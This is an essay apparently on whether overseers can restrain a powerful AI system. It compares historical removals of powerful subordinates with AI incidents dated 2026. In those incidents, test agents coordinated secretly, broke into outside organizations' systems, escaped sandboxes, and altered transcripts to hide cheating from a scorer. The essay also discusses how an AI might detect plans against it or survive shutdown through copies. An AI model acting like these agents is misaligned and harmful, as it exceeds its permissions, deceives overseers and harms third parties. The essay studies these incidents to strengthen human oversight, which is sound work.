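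The sources may make Sejanus look more dangerous than he was. Dio wrote about two centuries later. Tacitus, in *The Annals*, blames Sejanus for Tiberius's turn to tyranny, but his account of Sejanus's fall is lost. Champlin thinks that Dio's description of the Senate meeting goes back to an eyewitness, but that the surviving story of Sejanus's career is "thoroughly distorted by the outcome". He also agrees with earlier scholars that there is no good evidence of a conspiracy against Tiberius. If they are right, this famous success was partly a false alarm, because Sejanus had ruined many people but may never have intended to harm Tiberius.

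### Colleagues who moved first

Lavrenti Beria's colleagues are a closer match for the overseers of an AI system, because none of them was in charge alone. When Stalin died on March 5, 1953, Georgy Malenkov became premier of the Soviet Union. Beria became one of his deputies and ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which included the political police. Nikita Khrushchev worked in the party's central office, and hardly anyone thought he could defeat the others.

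Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* (2022) finds that Beria tried hard to be liked. He released Foreign Minister Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, cleared the name of another colleague's dead brother, and telephoned Khrushchev whenever a day passed without a call. He also forbade torture and proposed letting Soviet citizens live where they chose. His colleagues mostly agreed with these policies, but the policies' popularity counted against him because it might have made him too powerful.

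Beria's colleagues were more afraid of what the police knew. Several of them believed that he had used compromising material against them under Stalin, and he now controlled the archives and the eavesdropping equipment. His ministry had also begun sending its own reports on how the party was failing in Lithuania and Ukraine. The leadership supported the proposals in these reports but, as Torigian describes it, objected that Beria was using the police as a private source of information. An AI agent that reports to its overseers on one another's departments might alarm them for the same reason, even if every report were accurate.

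Time's *Khrushchev* includes Khrushchev's later account of Beria's arrest. The leaders' bodyguards obeyed Beria, and his police would be in the next room during any meeting, so he could have had everyone arrested. Khrushchev took Malenkov aside and told him that Beria was "sharpening his knives". This was risky because Malenkov was one of Beria's closest associates. After Malenkov agreed, they recruited General Moskalenko, who commanded the air defenses. Ten more generals and marshals joined him, including Georgy Zhukov, who had hated Beria for years.

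Soldiers normally had to give up their weapons on entering the Kremlin, so Nikolai Bulganin, another member of the leadership, arranged for this group to keep theirs. On June 26 they waited in a separate room while the Presidium, the party's leading body, met. Khrushchev denounced Beria and moved to strip him of his posts. As Khrushchev remembered it, Malenkov panicked, skipped the vote and pressed a hidden button to summon the generals. Zhukov ordered Beria to put his hands up. The army then held him in a bunker, where he could not contact the police.

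Beria's opponents arrested him 113 days after Stalin's death, which supports the view that people act in time. The case also suggests that a regular meeting is not enough when the subordinate is present and his guards are outside. Beria's opponents decided to act before the meeting and used it to carry out the arrest. By Torigian's account, quite a few members of the Presidium may have been unsure whether the arrest was proper, or may have seen false evidence. The organizers needed a handful of leaders and some soldiers more than a majority, so they could surprise the people most likely to hesitate.

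Each additional ally made the plan more likely to succeed but harder to keep secret. Khrushchev's account names or counts 13 people besides himself: Malenkov, Bulganin, Moskalenko and the ten other officers. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all 13 would keep it was only about half. With a 99 percent chance each, that rises to 88 percent. Organizers can improve these odds by telling each person as late as possible, but that leaves everyone little time to question the evidence.

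Beria's colleagues also moved against his allies. The authorities arrested his interior minister in Ukraine four days later, according to a note to a telegram from Britain's Commonwealth Relations Office (1953). In early July the party's Central Committee met to condemn Beria without letting him speak. The minutes, *Beria is Condemned* (Central Committee CPSU, 1953), list seven main speakers for one evening, including Patolichev, the party chief in Belorussia, whom Beria had tried to replace a month earlier. Beria wrote to the premier from custody, addressing him as "Dear Georgii" and blaming himself for his own behavior (*Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*). Torigian thinks the letter shows that the arrest shocked Beria. A court tried Beria and six aides in December, and all seven died immediately after sentencing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Izvestia Relates Last Moments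 of Stalin's Police Chief*.

Khrushchev had a strong motive to exaggerate his own courage, and historians still do not know for certain who first proposed Beria's arrest. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Paper Details 1953 Arrest of Beria* reported that a Moscow weekly had printed Khrushchev's account after a long silence in the Soviet press and history books about how the arrest happened. Three weeks after the arrest, British officials were considering two opposite theories, that Beria had resisted the new leadership's concessions or that he had wanted to take them further. Torigian's evidence suggests that policy had little to do with the arrest.

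### Ministers whom the ruler protected

In France, two groups of plotters failed to bring down Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII's first minister, while the king still supported him. Richelieu ran an effective spy service, filled offices with his own followers and took power away from the great nobles, many of whom hated him. His most dangerous opponent was his own protégé, the young marquis of Cinq-Mars, a friend's son. Richelieu expected to control him easily when he became the king's favorite in 1639, but Cinq-Mars urged Louis to dismiss or even execute the cardinal.

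Louis kept Richelieu as his minister. Cinq-Mars, the king's favorite, then took part in a failed rebellion, and in 1642 he conspired with the king's brother and with Spain, which was at war with France. The plotters wanted to dismiss or murder Richelieu and make a peace that would return the strongholds Spain had lost. Spain assembled 18,000 men to help them. The plotters were careless about their meetings, and Richelieu's spies discovered the plot in June. Louis had Cinq-Mars arrested, and he was executed in September at the age of 22. Richelieu died of natural causes less than three months later.

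Cinq-Mars had access to Louis XIII, the only person who could dismiss Richelieu with an order, but he ruined whatever chance this gave him by allying with Spain. The alliance turned a complaint about a minister into treason against the king. If overseers asked a competitor or a foreign government to help restrain their own company's AI system, their colleagues might start discussing the overseers' loyalty instead of the system.

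Louis died in May 1643, and his widow, Anne of Austria, governed for their four-year-old son with Cardinal Mazarin as her minister. Many of Richelieu's enemies came back from exile expecting to recover their lands and offices. The duke of Beaufort and the duchess of Chevreuse led a group called the Importants, who wanted peace with Spain and a minister of their own choosing. In late August they planned to have Mazarin murdered. He found out, and Anne had Beaufort arrested on September 2. Beaufort spent the next five years in prison, and most of the other leaders had to leave the court.

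Mazarin had been in charge for only a few months, so he was not yet deeply entrenched, but Anne's support was enough to save him. She remained loyal through the Fronde, a much larger revolt that drove him out of France twice in the early 1650s, and he returned to govern until he died in 1661. A coalition that forces out an agent while the most powerful overseer still wants it may remove it only temporarily.

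These plots are weaker evidence about overseers than Beria's removal. The nobles had no authority over either cardinal, and many of them mainly wanted to regain what they had lost. Much of what we know about their plans also comes from investigations by the winning side.

### The mayors who replaced their kings

The Merovingian kings of the Franks ruled much of what is now France and western Germany. The mayor of the palace was originally the manager of the king's household. He controlled access to the king, helped decide who received royal land and offices, and eventually led the army. When King Dagobert I died in 639, mayors governed for his two young sons. Several later kings also came to the throne as children. Each new king had to build his own authority, while the leading family of mayors passed its land, followers and experience from father to son.

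People tried to restrain individual mayors. Around 656, a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on the throne of the eastern kingdom, but his enemies captured and executed him. Around 680, an opponent murdered Ebroin, the mayor of the western kingdom. Other men took over the job in both kingdoms. Killing a mayor did not weaken the office, because nobles were fighting over who should hold it rather than how much power it should have.

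In 687, Pippin II of the eastern kingdom defeated his western rivals. His son Charles Martel was powerful enough to leave the throne empty after the Merovingian king died in 737. Charles's own sons faced revolts and put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne in 743, presumably because a legitimate king made their rule easier to accept. One of the sons, Pippin III, later asked the pope whether a man without power should be called king, and the pope said no. In 751 Pippin deposed Childeric and became king himself, and the nobles accepted him. His men cut off Childeric's long hair, a mark of Merovingian kingship, and sent him to a monastery.

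Sixty-four years passed between Pippin II's victory and the change of dynasty, so his family could exercise most of a king's power for two generations without taking the title. This is the nearest historical parallel to the fear that overseers will keep their authority over an AI system but lose everything that made that authority useful. It suggests that waiting for an open seizure of power is a mistake, because the seizure may come long after anyone could have prevented it.

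The best-known description of the last kings comes from Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne. He portrays them as useless, sitting on a throne, repeating rehearsed answers and traveling by ox-cart. He had good reason to make the old dynasty look ridiculous. Court records show that around 700 a king was still deciding cases against the mayor's own sons. The loss of royal power was therefore probably slower and less complete than Einhard implies, and it might have remained reversible for longer.

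### The cases side by side

| | Sejanus, 31 | Beria, 1953 | Richelieu, 1642 | Mazarin, 1643 | Frankish mayors, to 751 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of influence | The guard and access to the emperor | Police, files and eavesdropping | The king's support and good spies | The regent's support | Land, offices, the army and young kings |
| Who distrusted him | The emperor and, privately, senators | Several colleagues and generals | Nobles and the king's favorite | Nobles back from exile | Rival nobles and perhaps some kings |
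| Why they waited | The guard was loyal to him | His men guarded their meetings | They hoped to persuade the king | They hardly waited | Kings were weak, and nobles wanted the office |
| What made them move | Senators treated him as emperor | Fear of his files and popularity | The king would not dismiss him | The regent kept him in office | Individual mayors' ambitions |
| How they conferred | By a trusted messenger at night | In person, a few at a time | In secret, but carelessly | Within a circle of nobles | Never as a lasting coalition |
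| How they dealt with his protectors | A new commander and a reward | Armed generals in the next room | A Spanish army that came too late | They had no answer to the regent | They fought the mayor's army |
| What followed | Execution and a long purge | Execution, and Khrushchev's rise | The favorite's execution | Prison and exile for the plotters | The mayors became kings |
| Weakness of the sources | Hostile, and mostly late | Organizers' own accounts | Largely the winners' evidence | Largely the winners' evidence | The new dynasty's writers |

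In both successful removals, the organizers dealt with the subordinate's armed protectors before accusing him. The emperor and Beria's colleagues also had authority of their own, so soldiers and officials could obey them without feeling like rebels, whereas obeying the conspirators in the French plots meant disobeying the ruler.

Sejanus and Beria both had excellent sources of information but missed the plans against them. The planners met in person and told very few others. These cases support the idea that overseers can confer without the agent finding out, at least when the agent depends on human informers.

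None of the five cases had a trigger or an agreed procedure for removing the subordinate, so they cannot show how much such preparation helps. Where a good procedure exists, a minister who loses support may simply resign, which attracts less attention. European favorites who fell after about 1650 more often retired quietly than were executed. This change probably made removal safer for everyone involved, because a minister who expects a pension has less reason to start a civil war.

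### What the statistics can add

Svolik (2012) modeled how dictators outgrow their allies and collected data on dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2008. According to McGovern's summary in *Dictators Who Dominate* (2016), about two-thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. Insiders therefore removed nearly half of all the dictators in the data, despite the danger of trying.

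Half of the dictators lasted no more than three and a half years, but about one in ten survived for 20 years or more, which raised the average to 7.2 years. This fits the idea that powerful people can usually be removed, but a few become very hard to remove.

McGovern argues that some dictators prevent their allies from organizing against them by purging some of them. A purge is dangerous at first because it creates enemies, but it also breaks the relationships through which the remaining allies could have organized. Sejanus did something similar to the emperor's family. An AI system could weaken its overseers' trust in each other without arresting anyone, as in Rushing's example of a politician who learns to distrust a loyal adviser.

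The political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the head of government, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *coups and regimes*, which draws on their data, reports 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. An older count for 1950 to 2021 has 244 successes. The overall success rate is 50 percent, but it varies widely between countries. In Haiti, 9 of 13 attempts succeeded, and in Venezuela none of 13 did.

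Overseers who distrust an agent cannot infer from a success rate of one in two that they have an even chance, because plotters usually try when they think they can win, and the data leave out everyone who stayed silent or whose plan the police discovered before it became an open attempt. The 491 attempts took place over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there was an attempt in about 4 percent of them. In the other years, the ruler's colleagues may have been satisfied or afraid, and the data do not distinguish between the two. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* adds that the definition excludes attempts to limit a ruler's authority without removing him. The figures therefore do not cover the equivalent of cutting some of an AI system's permissions, which would often be the most sensible kind of restraint.

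The figures also concern rulers, so Sejanus and Beria would not appear in them, whereas overseers want to restrain a subordinate. Dismissing a subordinate is usually much easier than removing a ruler, since governments routinely replace ministers. The data on rulers become relevant only when a subordinate has grown so powerful that dismissing him would be like overthrowing a government, and no comparable count exists for such subordinates.

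Famous cases are also a biased sample because people are more likely to remember a commander who may have betrayed his emperor than one who served loyally for decades. A strong subordinate does not always become a threat. William Cecil was Elizabeth I's leading minister for 40 years and died in office. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by rebels had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes, although they more often shared power with military leaders by appointing a defense minister. Meng and Paine attribute the lower number of coups to the trust that leaders and commanders built while fighting together.

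Overseers would have less basis for similar trust in an AI system that has served them well. A rebel commander who could have changed sides during a long war, and didn't, has shown his loyalty through some personal sacrifice. An AI system that behaves well while people can easily shut it down has shown much less. The company may also replace it with a different model, which would not have earned that good record.

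### Which lessons carry over to AI

Killing or imprisoning a human subordinate usually ends the danger from him. Sejanus's supporters followed him for the favors he could grant, and they abandoned him within an hour of his losing that power. A copy of an AI system, however, has the same aims as the original and does not need favors from it. Beria's colleagues found it difficult to arrest him and his aides in the right order, but they knew there was only one of him. Overseers who shut down an AI system must also confirm that no copy is running elsewhere, which may take much longer than the shutdown.

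Overseers can correct a mistake more easily than Tiberius could because they can save a copy of the system. A commander whom Tiberius had arrested and then reinstated would have remembered the arrest and probably wanted revenge, but an AI system restarted from a copy saved before its suspension need not remember the suspension or the investigation.

An AI agent that thinks faster than its overseers has more time to recognize a plan against it. The plan against Sejanus worked partly because he sat through a long letter without realizing where it was leading. If the reading took half an hour, an agent that thought 50 times as fast as a person would have had the equivalent of 25 hours to consider it. Months of mixed signals would help such an agent even more. Overseers who face a fast system should therefore cut its access before they explain why, as Macro moved the guards before the consul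 opened the letter.

An AI system that carries its overseers' messages is better placed to detect plans against it than Sejanus or Beria was. Sejanus depended on what informers chose to tell him, and Beria's police could not listen to every conversation. The system can read every message, and may also detect that five directors have canceled their appointments for the same afternoon and left their phones at home. This is another reason to hold meetings without devices routinely, since any one of them is then less likely to stand out.

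These tricks may no longer work on an AI system. Any system trained on large amounts of text has probably learned how Macro deceived Sejanus, and how Beria's friends planned his arrest while still taking his calls. A suspicious system could treat sudden praise as a warning. This would be a problem even for overseers who meant their praise, and it is a good reason to rely on control of the machines instead of deception.

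The overseers' greatest advantage is that they control the machines. An AI system runs on hardware that other people own, and it has no troops. A technician who disconnects it does not have to fear that its guards will shoot her, so a failed attempt should be far less dangerous for her than it would have been for Khrushchev. This would change if overseers let the system control weapons, as governments do in the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario.

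People who think history favors the overseers also have to explain why anyone risked leading a coalition. Many of those who moved against a powerful subordinate were rivals who wanted his position. Macro received Sejanus's command, and Khrushchev went on to lead the Soviet Union. Cinq-Mars and Beaufort hoped for similar rewards. Ambition solved the free-rider problem because the leaders of a successful coalition gained far more than those who stayed out.

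An overseer who restrains an AI system may get nothing comparable. Some people and companies would still benefit, such as a manager whose department the system had taken over or a company that sells a competing model. They might provide the leadership a coalition needs, but they would also have reasons to attack a safe system.

The most ambitious rivals might want to keep the system and retrain it to serve them, which Khrushchev could not have done with Beria. The other members of a coalition therefore have reason to agree, before they act, on who will hold the system afterward.

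## How quickly AI systems were restrained in 2025 and 2026

The companies that restrained AI systems in 2026 logged many of their alarms and decisions to the minute and have published some of these records, whereas historians can only guess when Tiberius first became alarmed about Sejanus. The best-known case from 2025 is less informative, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to update a product and brought it back within days. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers.

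### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could exploit weaknesses in software, so OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment it believed was isolated.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone found one another through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly,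 and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

The agents overcame some of the difficulties that hinder overseers. More than 50 of them found the board within a few hours, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. The people at OpenAI pooled their knowledge much more slowly.

OpenAI's technical report on the attack traces the problem to May, when agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal server. Around May 26, an internal team noticed some of this activity and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and recognized that the agents were using the server as a message board. The people on call still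 advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On July 4 the agents' traffic made the server unavailable. The next day OpenAI discovered that agents had gained control of it. The company took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

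Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and said it had notified law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

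On July 19 the security tool raised another alert at OpenAI, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the test. In that time, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They compared findings with Hugging Face, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

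By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the internal model family that had done most of the damage. On July 29, it found and shut down another version it had missed, even though it owned the computers and had been looking hard for the model.

OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner. The staff who saw the message board in June did not think stopping the test was necessary, and the leaders who might have disagreed did not know about the board. Fear does not seem to explain the delay, since the staff could have recommended stopping the test at little risk to themselves. OpenAI lacked triggers for action in June, and has since promised to define which signs of misbehavior staff must escalate and who may pause a system or allow it to restart.

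The account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from the company itself. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or the agents' behavior in May. The investigators spent six days at the company and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR was also not fully independent of OpenAI, because it would need the company's permission to return. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

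### Break-ins that took longer to find

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened both public and nonpublic files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on September 10. The authorities said the agent had not accessed personal data.

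OpenAI took 54 days to find the break-in and another 30 to report it. The slow detection may reflect how hard it is to spot one improper action among a very large number of ordinary ones. The delay in reporting is harder to excuse, even if OpenAI needed some of that time to work out what the agent had opened, because the portal's owners could not respond to the break-in until they knew about it.

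Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests that dated back to April. The tests were misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI had made its own disclosure nine days before Anthropic's, which may have led Anthropic to check its records.

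More cases kept appearing, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Any average of detection times is therefore too low, because it leaves out the break-ins that nobody has found yet, which take the longest to find.

### The alarm of September 20

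In August, OpenAI announced a rule that comes close to the triggers described earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June the test had continued. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

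Thirty-three days later, an agent in a training run found an indirect route to the internet and used it to question a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began investigating three minutes after that. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were then unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alarm, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

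This was five times as long as the rule allowed, if the alarm fell under it. But it was much faster than in the summer, when 22 days passed between the June 27 alert and the decision to stop the test. The arrangements OpenAI made in August worked well until a person had to take over from the machine. An automatic stop can make people slower to act when it fails, because they may assume that a run that is still going has passed some check.

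OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar routes. The monitoring system had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Sometimes an agent was judged to have failed to get out because it had not obtained the information it sought, although it had sent requests to outside services. A trigger based on what the agent tried to do would avoid this mistake.

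OpenAI abandoned the model, even though its training had correctly penalized the behavior. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

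The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI says it lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which implies a start on September 20, when staff stopped the affected run. OpenAI publicly announced the wider pause only six days before it ended. The public did not learn that training had resumed until about three weeks after the fact, on October 23, when OpenAI described the new safeguards in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A competitor that had held back because of OpenAI's pause would have been acting on outdated information for most of October.

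During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out, reach the internet and communicate with agents that should have been isolated from them. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several other flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

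OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending it against other models. This is sensible if the models are trustworthy, since they evidently find flaws that people miss. But the people who decide when a pause can end will then increasingly rely on systems much like the ones they paused.

### How long each step took

| Incident | Began | First noticed | Operator knew | Restraint | Whose agreement it took |
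|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's internal server | June 26 | Related activity on June 27 | July 5 | Server offline July 5; tests resumed July 7 | OpenAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | During the attack, by Hugging Face | July 20 | Test stopped July 19–20; models shut down July 23–29 | OpenAI |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | August 11 | No separate step reported | OpenAI |
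| Anthropic's test breaches | April | By July 30 | By July 30 | Some tests and training paused for several weeks | Anthropic |
| Internet access during a training run | September 20 | After about 15 minutes | After about 18 minutes | Run stopped after nearly 3 hours; wider pause ended October 1 | OpenAI |

These cases test how fast people detect a problem, decide what to do and coordinate within an organization. They are a much weaker test of whether several overseers would unite against an agent that had gained influence over some of them, because in each case a single company could impose the restraint, and none of the systems is known to have swayed the people who made the decision.

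The companies also had little reason to protect the models they shut down. OpenAI shut down the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a prototype that only a small number of its staff used for research. It kept selling the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which many people depended on, and reported no effect on the availability of its products. OpenAI had a good reason to treat the two differently, since the version of GPT-5.6 Sol on sale had safeguards that the tested version lacked.

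Most of the delay came before the companies knew what their systems had done. OpenAI took a few days after July 20 to shut down the model family, whereas the Medicare break-in went unnoticed for almost two months. The June 27 alert is a partial exception. Staff saw that agents were misusing the server but let the test continue, though they did not discover the takeover itself until July 5.

### From private worry to joint action

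In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to slow AI development. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said she had signed it along with 1,385 others, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of the staff at the leading AI companies.

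A public list of signatures shows worried employees that they are not alone. It also makes each of them safer, because a company would struggle to fire a tenth of its staff. The letter also addressed the usual objection that a company that slows down alone will fall behind, by pointing out that a government could slow down every company. But the signatories, like the safety team in *AI 2027*, had no authority to order a halt.

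Their employers joined in on September 12, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to do the same at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

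The rivals came close to creating common knowledge by saying this publicly. But their statements are weak evidence of what they will do, as they are among free riders, because every company gains if its rivals slow down. The only specific promise was to admit evaluators, which a company can do without falling behind.

Even that promise took time to carry out. On October 9, OpenAI was still finalizing its contracts with outside assessors. Later that month, Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, but not to information on subjects such as model design. OpenAI said it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

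Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that there was no need for an industry-wide slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. That same week he had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, and a few days later he signed the voluntary accord with the American companies. He seems to have been willing to support checks on AI as long as they did not slow its development.

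The timing suggests that public incidents did more than private warnings to get people to act together. An internal team's observation in May and the alert in June changed very little. After Hugging Face and OpenAI went public in July, OpenAI invited outside investigators, paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. This fits the earlier result that public evidence helps a coalition more than private evidence of the same quality. But the public evidence here was also far more alarming, because it concerned an attack on another company rather than notes on a server, and either difference could explain the response.

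### What it cost to speak up

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently expressed alarm publicly about AI or OpenAI's conduct. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz considered them central to both the staff letter and the METR and Redwood investigation.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that their warnings had nothing to do with its action against them. It also refers to another breach of trust that it has not described. The researchers believe the company was punishing them for their safety work, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says he was told he had dealt with an outsider through unapproved channels. The company suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an external safety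 researcher, and its security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. For other employees, the loss from a failed attempt, c, depends on what they believe happened. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the researchers fear their dismissal has discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI replied that it encourages such disagreement and will keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. Employees will speak up as before if they believe OpenAI and will think that c has risen if they don't.

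The dispute also complicates the advice that overseers should have their own communication channel. Worried employees want to reach outsiders without going through the people they are worried about, but a company has legitimate reasons to stop staff from discussing trade secrets on private phones. An approved channel to an outside evaluator, with no way for managers to read or close it, would meet both needs better than secret messages.

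### Within weeks, or only after harm

People who expect overseers to act in time can point to how much happened in two months. OpenAI blocked the test on the day it linked its agents to the attack, and OpenAI (2026) announced by July 29 that METR and Redwood were studying the incident. The company had a 30-minute rule in place four weeks after its public admission. Rival chief executives agreed less than four weeks after that. OpenAI held back even though it described great costs and delays to its research. By September, staff needed hours instead of weeks to stop a misbehaving agent.

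The same dates also support the view that overseers will act too late. OpenAI had warnings from May onward, and it restarted its tests four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The agents began the attack less than three days after the first message on their main board, and OpenAI took another nine days to discover that it was responsible. Its long pauses came after break-ins or escapes, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

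People did learn quickly, as the optimists say, but the agents they learned from left an enormous written record and were apparently pursuing little more than a good score. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. The agents did this to hide cheating from the scorer, which was not checking for it. If a more capable system altered its records to mislead its overseers, they might never be alerted, and the time they needed to shut it down after an alert would matter less.

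OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that companies can also act before any harm occurs. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. However, OpenAI had already been through a summer of embarrassing incidents, and no customers could demand the model back because it had never been released.
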